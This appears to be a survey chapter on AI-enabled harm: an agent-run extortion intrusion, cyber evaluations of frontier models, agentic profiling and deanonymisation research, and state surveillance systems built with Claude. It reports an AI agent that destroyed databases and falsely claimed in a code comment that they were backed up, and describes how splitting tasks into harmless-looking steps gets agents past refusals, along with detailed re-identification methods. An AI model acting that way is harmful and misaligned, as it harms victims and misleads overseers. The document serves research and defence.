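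The word "entirely" is accurate for the actions from the first break-in to the ransom demand, but not for the preparation, because somebody had to set up the agent and the servers it used. Clark could not see the agent's instructions, so nobody outside the operation knows whether a person picked the target. The agent also logged in to the second server with an administrator's password that Clark never saw it steal, so a person may have supplied it. ITPro reported that the operation "still needed a human in the loop". The notes for the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an interview with Clark and a colleague, mention direction by a threat actor and call the case only "one of the first".

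The victim could not have recovered the records by paying, because the agent displayed the encryption key it generated only once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. The Bitcoin address in the extortion demand appears in technical documentation as a standard example, but it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Clark could not tell whether the agent had reproduced the address from its training data or the operator controlled it.

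It is also unclear how much the agent stole from its main target. According to a comment in its code, the databases were "already backed up" to another server before the agent deleted them, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. Clark's evidence is therefore stronger for destruction than for theft. An extortionist who checked the agent's work would surely have kept the key, so the mistakes make it more believable that the agent acted alone. They also suggest that an operator who leaves everything to an agent can ruin a victim without making any money.

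Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reported that the same operator launched a follow-up campaign within three weeks, using a program built to destroy AI model files.

### What stronger models can do

Attackers in Anthropic's 2026 intrusion cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, and says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The cases therefore show what attackers did with models weaker than the best available. The safeguards may explain why Anthropic found no such activity on its strongest models, but it may also have missed some. At least one criminal, GTG-50020, wanted a stronger model and spent a long time trying to get access to an unreleased one.

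The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps. In tests on this network, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security controls, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into on every attempt. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed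 every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

The lowest demand in the 2025 extortion campaign was $75,000. One payment of that size would cover about 446 attempts at $168 each. Real attacks would succeed less often than those in the test because of the test's conditions.

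The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past them, and could lose the account partway through an attack. The result is more relevant to someone who manages to remove the safeguards, or to a future open-weight model with similar abilities. Open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in the AI Security Institute's 2025 evaluations. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but the institute cautions that the narrowing does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent advances.

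No security team was defending the simulated network either. A team would have had up to 15 hours to notice the intrusion. The setup error that Thesis9 mentions gave the models a further advantage. The test is good evidence that the models can find and complete a long attack on a well-secured network without human help, but much weaker evidence about how often they would succeed against a company that monitors its network.

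OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute says its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on complete attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still solved none of the "elite" challenges.

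### Familiar methods, less labour

Most of the methods in these cases are old, which could suggest that little has changed. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on security tools that anyone can download for free. JadePuffer used flaws and default settings that had been public for years, and Clark writes that none of its techniques was "novel or sophisticated". Happe and colleagues also found that attackers rarely use language models for novel attacks.

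Most of the intrusions relied on known weaknesses, though GTG-10007 and the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations both found flaws that nobody had reported before. A server with current updates and no default passwords would have stopped much of what JadePuffer tried, whether the attacker was an agent or a person.

The argument does not justify dismissing the cases, because the number of victims depends on labour as well as technique. GTG-1002's members needed only minutes to supervise hours of skilled work. GTG-50020 adapted one successful attack to about 30 companies in four days. Clark expects agents to let attackers try every old flaw on every neglected server with almost no effort, including the servers of organisations that would not have been worth a human attacker's time.

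The evidence on speed is less complete. JadePuffer's 31-second repair was measured directly, and Clark is right that a person would have taken much longer. But neither he nor Anthropic compares whole intrusions with similar thefts by people working without AI, and a skilled criminal with a valid password may never have needed long. The speed still matters to defenders, because the ShinyHunters affiliates who took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours could have finished overnight, before a security team that reviews its alerts each morning saw the first one.

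## Building a profile of a person from public traces

People can lose privacy without anyone breaking into a system. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a student in China whose university published promotional articles about students who entered competitions. The articles included the student's photograph and major, although the student had objected. Hardly anyone read them at the time, but the student later discovered that searching WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, for a region and a name brought them up. An online post about this drew more than 2,000 comments, in which the most prominent feeling was helplessness.

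Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the student could be wronged by the use of information that was already public. The theory holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Each flow has a sender, a recipient, a subject, a type of information and terms for sharing it. The university published the articles to promote itself, so a stranger who uses them to investigate one student breaks those terms. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an AI developer's rule that follows similar reasoning. Under that rule, an assistant should give out a public official's office phone number but not their personal number, even if the personal number is online.

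Checking each flow of information separately can still miss the harm, because facts that are harmless alone may reveal something sensitive when combined. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that this "mosaic effect" is an old problem for keepers of statistical databases and classified documents. Agents make it harder to manage because they can find new sources as they work, so nobody can list the possible combinations in advance. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives an everyday example in which a person confides in a friend, the friend mentions the secret at a dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. Each conversation is unremarkable, but together they pass the secret to someone who was never supposed to hear it.

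### Three tiers of exposure

Chen and colleagues divide what a stranger can learn about a person into three tiers, according to how much work the model has to do. A search engine can find directly searchable information, such as an email address, by matching keywords. Inferred information is a fact that one source implies but doesn't state. Aggregated information is a conclusion that can be drawn only by combining several sources.

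Suppose a stranger knows only that Ana Ruiz is a physiotherapist at a certain clinic. A simple search finds the clinic's website, which lists her work email address and her hours, including a late shift on Thursdays. In a comment on a newspaper story about roadworks, she says the drilling outside the old brewery wakes her baby every morning. She doesn't give her address, but a model can infer that she has a small child and lives near the brewery. A running club's newsletter mentions that her husband leads its Thursday evening session. Together, the three pages suggest that on Thursday evenings a babysitter is alone with the child in a home near the brewery. Each page was published for an ordinary reason, and none contains this information on its own. The conclusion may be wrong, since a grandparent could live with the family, but a stranger might act on it anyway.

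Researchers were inferring traits from people's writing long before language models, as *Beyond PII* (2025) notes, but the models made it more accurate and easier to do at scale. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), GPT-4 used Reddit users' comments to infer where they lived, with 86% accuracy. GPT-4 worked only from the text it was given in that study, whereas an agent can also search for new pages and combine the information on them.

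Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate the three tiers in six invented situations, such as dating and online gaming. The participants found aggregated information the most invasive, but their views on whether systematically profiling someone from public data invades that person's privacy ranged from "not an invasion" to very severe. The researchers recruited through academic networks, and most participants were men, so the survey is weak evidence about what the public thinks.

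### An agent against human investigators

Chen and colleagues built an agent called IcebergExplorer to measure how much a stranger could find out about someone. It writes search queries from the information it already has about a person and discards results that look irrelevant or repetitive. It reads the remaining pages and images, checks that they are about the right person, and adds, corrects or deletes facts in a running profile. At the end of each round, it draws conclusions from multiple sources and notes gaps in the profile, which guide the next round of searches. It runs for at most five rounds.

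Chen and colleagues picked 30 people at random from the first authors at a recent computer science conference and obtained their consent. They gave the agent only each person's name and main affiliation. Two annotators then checked every fact by hand and removed duplicates. Both reviewed about 30% of the samples and agreed on more than 95% of those. The researchers also gave the same task to ordinary chatbots and to three "human experts", who were computer science PhD students rather than professional investigators.

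| Method | Requests refused | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | 0% | 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o with web search and reasoning | 0% | 9 | 92% | 4 min 38 s |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 30% | 70 | 92% | 5 min 15 s |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 3% | 101 | 79% | 13 min 30 s |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 96 | 93% | 20 min 57 s |
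| Human experts | not applicable | 15 | 100% | 18 min 14 s |

The best run used Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost less than $3 per person. The agent found 96 facts with 93% accuracy, so about seven were wrong, while the students found 15 facts and made no mistakes. The agent also matched a genuine photograph to the right person 83% of the time, compared with 40% for the students.

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues claim accuracy above 90% within 10 minutes for under $3. The GPT-4o run was within that time, finding 70 facts in about five minutes. The Gemini run took 21 minutes, slightly longer than the students needed, but it found more and cost less than they did.

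Most of the gain seems to come from the scaffold. GPT-4o found 9 facts as a chatbot with search and reasoning, and 70 inside IcebergExplorer, at the same accuracy. The chatbot answers after a few searches, while the agent uses each discovery to look for the next.

Counting facts overstates the harm, however. The agent mostly found accomplishments and online profiles, which the survey participants rated 3.1 and 4.1 out of 7 for sensitivity. It found almost nothing about health or finances, which they rated 7. Much of a computer scientist's 96-fact profile could probably have come from a CV.

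The most worrying results came from combining sources. In one case from a second study, the agent followed a link from a participant's homepage to a social media account about hobbies. The account showed visits to cafés near work in one city, weekend posts from another city and regular meals at expensive restaurants. The agent used these posts to work out the participant's weekly travel routine, where the family home was and roughly how wealthy the participant was. The participant confirmed all of it and was shocked.

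In that second study, 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations checked what the agent found about them. Using GPT-4.1, it found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92% of them correct. Its accuracy with GPT-4.1 had been only 79% for the computer scientists. The volunteers could confirm things about their own lives that an outside annotator could not, which may explain some of the difference.

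The researchers also tested whether the profiles would help someone target the volunteers. They used the profiles to generate job suggestions, product recommendations and titles for online posts, and mixed these with suggestions based on less information. The volunteers, who did not know which were which, gave the profile-based suggestions 70% to 97% of their votes, depending on the comparison. This shows that the profiles captured people's interests, but the test did not measure whether the volunteers would fall for a scam.

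### When models refuse

Chen and colleagues measured how often models from 2024 and 2025 refused to profile people. Without web search, Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro 70%, GPT-4o 10% and DeepSeek V3 none. These refusals protected hardly anyone, because almost all the answers the models did give were wrong. With web search, some of the answers were accurate, and none of the ordinary chatbots refused.

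Google's Deep Research, a tool for longer investigations that also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused every request. The same model refused only 3% inside IcebergExplorer, probably because IcebergExplorer splits the job into harmless-looking parts, such as rating a search result or extracting facts from a page.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a phishing study with 101 recruits. An agent built profiles from public web pages, and about half of the recruits received personalised emails based on these profiles. The models never refused to gather the information, which was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and wrong in 4%.

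Newer chatbots often refuse blunt requests. In January 2026, Sherman asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four declined (*Dear Chatbots*, 2026). This was an easy test, since he did not name anyone. When he asked where else he could look, Gemini named several people-search websites. ChatGPT described such services in general terms, and named ten when he asked for a list. GPT-5 sometimes refuses too much. In *ToolSmith* (2026), it declined to identify people even when the answer was a well-known fact about a public figure.

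Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT between March and May 2026 and received substantive help with 33. The requests ranged from camera networks to tracking individuals and were not a representative sample, and the study tested advice and code rather than real profiles. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety report on a product that can browse the web, reports a score of 0.932 on the company's harder test of personal-data requests, which means about one response in 15 was unsafe.

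None of these tests split the whole job into small steps for a 2026 model, as IcebergExplorer does. They show that many chatbots now recognise an obvious request for private information, but they don't show whether those chatbots would recognise the same request when it is split into steps.

### Why the information is exposed, and which defences failed

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to six properties of public information. The information persists because archives and mirror sites keep copies of deleted pages. People make it linkable by connecting their accounts and reusing usernames. Software can read details that people overlook, and seven of the 49 images the agent collected still contained hidden data such as the camera model or even the location. A rare username makes its owner identifiable among millions of people. Others can infer someone's politics from their likes and follows.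 Finally, they can combine the pieces, for example to work out a daily route from a workplace on LinkedIn and check-ins at a gym.

The researchers tested a defense that AI companies could use, a standing instruction for the model to refuse to profile people or infer sensitive facts about them. They tried it on four models at four stages of the agent's work. It blocked no attempts in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was GPT-4o when drawing conclusions across sources, where the instruction blocked 6.88% of attempts.

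This is strong evidence against relying on a written instruction, but Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that existing defences offer almost no resistance. A company can also use separate software to look for suspicious patterns across many requests from one account. The researchers recommend such filters but did not test them. Neither approach would constrain an operator who runs an open-weight model privately.

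Individuals can try to confuse the model by adding false details, or instructions to ignore its task, to their own pages. *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024) introduced this defence, which worked at most 0.23% of the time against IcebergExplorer. Even a better version would protect only the pages a person controls, and much of the information about the computer scientists came from university and academic sites.

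Removing information at its source worked better. The researchers used the agent's reports to help some volunteers ask publishers to delete their information, and the publishers took down the original pages and later copies. But 75% of the volunteers had found information published without their consent, and all of them felt they had no control over it.

Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers could expose less by stripping hidden data from images and documents, not linking people's profiles automatically, and using initials in award announcements where full names are unnecessary. These measures would have helped the student in China, but the researchers did not test how much less an agent would find.

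### Who is exposed

Academics are an unusually easy target because their publications, employers and professional profiles are all online. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason and describe the results as a possible upper limit. The second study suggests the method also works on other people, but it covered only 30 volunteers. Heiding and colleagues also recruited mainly around universities.

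*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li et al., 2025) provides better evidence about people outside academia. The system it describes inferred an average of 86 attributes per person from the posts and comments of 250 Reddit users. Human checkers reviewed a sample of the inferences that the system had rated as confident and agreed with all of them, though nobody could confirm them with the users. In a separate test on Twitter accounts, the system took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 per profile, while a person would have needed about an hour. But the Reddit users had written an average of 857 posts and comments, and Du and colleagues say the method works less well on people who post little.

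People who post little online can still be easy to find. In the United States, data brokers collect public records, link them to names and sell the results, often for a few dollars or less. In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré describes a December 2025 test that gave Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave correct current home addresses for ten of them and old addresses for seven more, and refused outright only once. In about a dozen cases it returned details of the wrong people, which could lead a stalker to a stranger's home. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests.

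The length of a profile is a poor measure of its danger. A stranger may find only one fact about someone with almost no online presence, but if that fact is a current home address, it can do more harm than 96 facts about a professor's career.

An operator's results also depend on whether the search starts from a real name or a pseudonym. Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who discussed sensitive matters tended to leave out identifying details, while those who were open about their identity shared fewer sensitive details. A search that starts from a name may therefore miss the most private material unless the operator can also link that person to their pseudonymous account.

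## Identifying the person behind a pseudonym

People often write about their health, their employer or their politics under usernames that their colleagues and relatives don't know. Re-identification can connect years of these posts to a real name. An operator may start with an account and look for its owner's name, perhaps to expose an anonymous critic. A stalker may know the victim's name and look for their hidden account. Someone may also link two pseudonymous accounts, so that a careless detail in one reveals who owns both.

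Most pseudonyms lasted because finding the person behind one took more work than it was worth. US law calls this kind of protection practical obscurity. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) gives a European example. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, because a search engine can interfere with privacy by gathering facts even when every source is public.

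### Matching records before language models

Removing names from data failed to protect people long before AI agents existed. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites a 2000 finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that ZIP code, date of birth and sex are enough to single out about 87% of Americans. If a ZIP code has 10,000 residents aged 0 to 80, there are about 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex, so most residents share theirs with nobody. Anyone with a list of names and the same three facts can put the names back on "anonymous" records.

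Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov did something similar with film ratings in work published in 2008. Netflix had released customers' ratings without their names, and they matched some of the customers to public profiles on the film site IMDb. They compared films, ratings and dates, giving more weight to obscure films because millions of people have rated the same blockbusters. They accepted the best match only if it scored much higher than the second-best.

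Both methods needed structured data, meaning tables in which every record has the same fields, so that a program can compare them field by field. A forum comment about a noisy street has no field for the writer's neighbourhood. Somebody had to read the comment and recognise the clue, which was too slow for thousands of accounts. Researchers also had to design a new scoring formula for each kind of data.

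Agents no longer need the formula. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents the Netflix task with only general instructions. The agents had to find one customer among 1,000 from a few ratings whose scores and dates the researchers had blurred. With two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found the right customer 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% or 60.2% for the older method, depending on how much error in the dates it allowed. An agent running Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time. With eight ratings, both agents and the older method were right at least 97% of the time, so on data this tidy, an agent mainly saves the work of designing the method.

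Ko and colleagues also tested less tidy data, the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They chose 40 histories with repeated searches for the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and an agent with web access identified the people behind 10 of them. The researchers confirmed each identification from public evidence. Because they picked promising cases from about 1.6 million histories, the result does not show that an agent could identify a quarter of AOL's users.

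### A four-stage method for ordinary writing

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) extends the Netflix approach to unstructured text. The method compares one account with a large set of candidate profiles and either picks a candidate or abstains. Its four stages are extract, search, reason and calibrate.

Suppose a forum user complains about night shifts at an animal hospital, mentions a ferry commute and gives advice on repairing accordions. In the extract stage, a language model reads the posts and summarizes the user as a veterinary nurse who lives on an island and repairs accordions. The Netflix attack did not need this stage because its ratings were already in a table.

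The search stage cuts thousands of candidates down to a shortlist. Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and selects the candidates nearest to the user. A profile that reads "animal care, Orkney" can be close to this user's description even if the two share no words. The Netflix attack also ranked candidates by similarity, but it compared them film by film and could only give its top-ranked candidate as an answer.

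In the reason stage, which had no equivalent in the Netflix attack, a language model then reads the shortlisted profiles and judges which, if any, belongs to the same person. It might reject the closest candidate because that person moved inland years ago, and choose a lower-ranked one whose profile mentions a folk band.

Calibration sets how confident the system must be before it names anyone. A strict threshold raises precision, because fewer of the names are wrong, but lowers recall, because the system withholds some correct matches. The Netflix attack set its threshold on the similarity score. Lermen and colleagues had a model rate its confidence in each match. In one test, they instead ranked all the proposed matches by having the model repeatedly compare two and choose the more plausible.

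They ran three tests in which they already knew the right answers.

| Test | Candidates | Netflix-style method: recall at 99% precision | Four stages: recall at 99% precision | Four stages: recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit users across film communities | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

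The first test started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The search stage alone reached 4.4% recall at 99% precision, so most of the improvement came from having a model read the shortlist. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because the researchers had to turn people's careers into 332 yes-or-no attributes to suit a formula designed for film ratings. The 45.1% recall is also uncertain, because the paper's analysis of different pool sizes gives 33.0% at the same precision with all 89,000 candidates, and the paper does not explain the difference.

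The film test suited the older method better, since both methods were given only people's opinions of films. It was also much harder, because nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, the four-stage method found 3.1% of those users, compared with 48.1% of users who had mentioned ten or more films in both places.

In the last test, Lermen and colleagues split individual Reddit users' histories in two, discarded a year of comments from the middle and tried to match the halves. Recall was high partly because both halves came from the same account. Someone who keeps a separate account for sensitive subjects may write about quite different things there.

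### An agent on the open web

The four-stage method needs a database of candidates, but Lermen and colleagues also built an agent that searches the web for the person instead. They selected 338 Hacker News users whose public biographies linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames, personal web addresses and other direct identifiers from the summary.

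The agent named 226 people correctly from these summaries, named 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86. The published counts leave one user unaccounted for. Recall was 67% and precision 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

The agent did less well in two small Reddit tests. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics but gave the wrong name for five others. Among 36 people who posted in a forum about software careers, it identified nine and made one mistake. Many of their comments covered general software topics and did not mention an employer or project that would distinguish one engineer from another.

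### Redacted interviews

In all these tests the researchers created the anonymity themselves. In December 2025 Anthropic published a set of interviews that offered a more realistic case. It had used an AI interviewer to ask 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and had redacted some identifying details. The interviewer promised participants in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Some of the scientists admitted doubts about their technical skills, and others criticised colleagues.

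Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interview transcripts in which scientists mentioned published work and used an agent to match six of the transcripts to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which identify the interviewee, but a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities.

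Lermen and colleagues then ran their agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. The other two people's academic records conflicted with the transcripts. The researchers had no list of participants, so they counted a name as correct if a person compared the transcript with the named scientist's public record and found the match convincing. They acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either study.

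Wen and Li extended the work to all 1,250 transcripts. Their first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 pointed to Anthropic's published dataset instead of a person. After repeating the searches, they kept 43 cases (3.4%) in which the same person came up in at least three of four runs. Repetition removes unstable guesses, but not mistakes that the agent makes every time. The share is far below nine in 33 partly because most participants had not described anything as easy to trace as a scientific paper.

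Li reported the problem to Anthropic a day after the release. The company replied that participants had consented to the publication of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026 it had clarified the dataset's description but had not withdrawn the transcripts. Rewriting the transcripts might have protected participants better than redacting them. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) found that having a language model rewrite interview transcripts reduced the number of people whom web-searching agents could identify.

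### When most accounts have no match

Every user in the Hacker News test had a public profile for the agent to find. Many ordinary accounts belong to people without one, and any name an agent gives for such an account will be wrong.

Suppose that only one account in ten has a findable owner, and that the agent still names the wrong person for about 7% of accounts, as it did in the test. Out of 1,000 accounts, the agent correctly names 67 of the 100 findable owners and gives about 70 wrong names overall. Its precision is then 67 out of 137, or 49%, compared with 90% in the test, even though the agent has not become any worse.

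Lermen and colleagues express the relationship as

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, and R is recall. W is the share of accounts with a match for which the system picks the wrong person, and F is the share of accounts without a match for which it names anyone. The illustration sets both W and F at 7%, but the value of F is a guess because every user in the Hacker News test had a match, so the test could not measure it.

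The researchers measured F with the divided Reddit histories. They added 5,000 accounts that had no match among the candidates and used a version of the four-stage method without the final ranking. With a strict enough threshold, the system found at least 9% of the people who had a match at 90% precision, even assuming that only one account in 10,000 had a match. An operator who cares about accuracy can therefore let the system miss most matches and rely on most of those it reports.

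The figure for one in 10,000 is fragile, however. When matches are that rare, 90% precision with 9% recall requires F to be below about one in a million, which a sample of 5,000 accounts cannot establish. The system must have named nobody among the 5,000 at that threshold, and a single wrong name would have cut the calculated precision to about 4%. If one account in ten has a match, the same mistake would lower precision by only about two percentage points, so the finding is much more reliable when matches are uncommon but not extremely rare.

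### Whether pseudonyms still protect people

Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymity no longer gives people meaningful protection online. Their argument depends on five premises:

1. Ordinary posts contain enough detail to single out their author.
2. Some of the same details appear elsewhere under the author's real name.
3. Most authors stayed anonymous because connecting the two took too much effort.
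4. Language models can now make the connection for a few dollars.
5. The models are right often enough for someone to act on the answer.

People vary greatly in how much detail they post, as the film test showed. It is harder to judge whether those details also appear under a real name, because the Hacker News users had publicly connected their accounts to their identities. They had little reason to hide, and probably wrote about their work more openly than someone with a secret would.

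Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall for this reason. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to real accounts, since a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about an average user. Even if it does carry over, precision could still fall, because it also depends on the rate of right guesses. If recall fell to 10% and wrong guesses stayed at 7%, precision would be only 59%. The rate of wrong guesses also varied in their own tests. It was 7% for the Hacker News users, 20% for the Reddit academics and 3% for the people in the careers forum, although the two Reddit groups were small.

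The team did not release its code or data, which makes exact replication difficult, but other researchers have since tested different groups of people. Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The best agents named 47% to 48% of them. On average, across all models, the agents confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, another sign of how exposed academics are. The people in this study had also sought publicity, so it remains unclear how well agents can identify people who are trying to hide.

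*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point. The study used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference, and the reviewers' names had never been made public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of them from the text alone, without searching the web. In a test on public writing, it was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of at least 25%. The reviewers had not volunteered their identities, but many had published work from which the model could have learned how they write.

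The same model gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by very active users. A username is not a real name, but the result suggests that if someone opens a second account for a sensitive subject, their comments there could reveal the first account. For users it did not recognise at all, the model was consistently right about only 0.4% of comments. Deleting old posts does not protect users from models already trained on them.

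The evidence on cost is the strongest part of the argument. AI companies could make identification more expensive again by blocking these requests, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic because their method, like the profiling agent IcebergExplorer, splits the job into harmless-looking steps such as summarising and ranking. Blocking also would not affect open-weight models, and two of these were among the five best configurations in Wen and Li's tests.

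Whether the models are accurate enough depends on who is using them. An operator who runs an agent on random accounts will either collect many wrong names or have to discard most of the right ones. Wrong names also do harm. In Wen and Li's study, when the right person appeared in the search results but the agent chose another answer, it named a specific innocent person 81.6% of the time.

An employer who wants to know which of 200 employees wrote an anonymous complaint has a much easier task, since the author is almost certainly on the staff list. When Desai and colleagues gave the model the names of 3,672 of the conference's reviewers, the share of reviews it attributed correctly rose from 55% to 76%. Whistleblowers and dissidents are more exposed than the results for random accounts suggest, because the people searching for them can often narrow down the candidates in advance.

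## Surveillance and dossiers on many people

Surveillance at scale means collecting data about a whole population or group, sorting the people in it and acting on the result, for instance by summoning some of them for questioning. A security service may want to watch everyone who belongs to a church, supports an opposition party or owns a mobile phone. This differs from a search for one person, such as an employer's attempt to identify the author of an anonymous complaint.

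AI can assist this surveillance in three ways. It can write the software that collects and stores the data, analyze the data to pick people out, and draft messages to targets and translate their replies. Anthropic's 2026 threat report contains cases of all three.

### Building the system

A consultant for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to do most of the engineering on a platform called Lakana 360. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice traffic. It can also match people against the national biometric register, recognise the voice of someone who has switched SIM cards and infer secret meetings. It flags anyone who uses encryption or a VPN (a service that hides internet traffic) as suspicious.

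An intelligence officer can enter any phone number and receive a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain records, but the consultant had this requirement removed from the dossier component. The component now has the court-order check off by default and keeps data indefinitely.

Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says the system covers 25 million phones, but the number of people is probably lower because one person can own several SIM cards. Anthropic says the service has deployed the platform, but does not say how many dossiers it has produced or whether any led to an arrest. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) and Traoré (2026), in *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l’utilisation de l'IA Claude*, both rely on Anthropic's account. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented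 Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. This record makes the platform more worrying, but does not show how the service uses it.

Two Iranian units, which Anthropic links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies, ran 16 Claude accounts between them. The unit in the city of Qom used Claude for its engineering work. It built tools to connect phone numbers and messaging accounts to real identities, a fake page to capture national identity numbers, and a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that harvested the identities of social media users.

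Both units fed data into a central case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman holds their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab labelled "action". The units shared no code or staff, yet each used Claude to fix the same technical problems with the system.

### Sorting people

The other Iranian unit has seven departments and offices across the provinces, and it used Claude mainly for analysis. It analyzed 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. At ten seconds per tweet, reading them would have taken a person about 430 hours. The unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about 18 a day. Anthropic does not say how many of those profiles Claude helped with.

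One operator in China used Claude to run what was probably an intelligence desk for religious affairs. Its targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Claude turned sources in several languages into Chinese-language dossiers with fixed templates, which covered the target's activities related to China, any scandals, and a "grab handle", something officials could use as leverage. The operator also collected floor plans of religious buildings.

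This office replaced many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month. Even at 2,000 a month, one person working full time would have only about five minutes to check each. Either the investigations are short, or officials are acting on claims about people that nobody has properly checked.

Anthropic also found three connected operations in China's local police and state security organs. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and asked it for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau then wrote up its workflow as a manual that would let colleagues repeat the work.

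Private companies sell this kind of analysis too. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off a commercial platform that it attributes to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting for it. The platform sorted social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf into six groups (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural) and produced Arabic briefings in the style of a government report. Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, described similar S2T products in 2023 after finding a company brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The brochure is independent evidence of what S2T offers, but not of its use of Claude.

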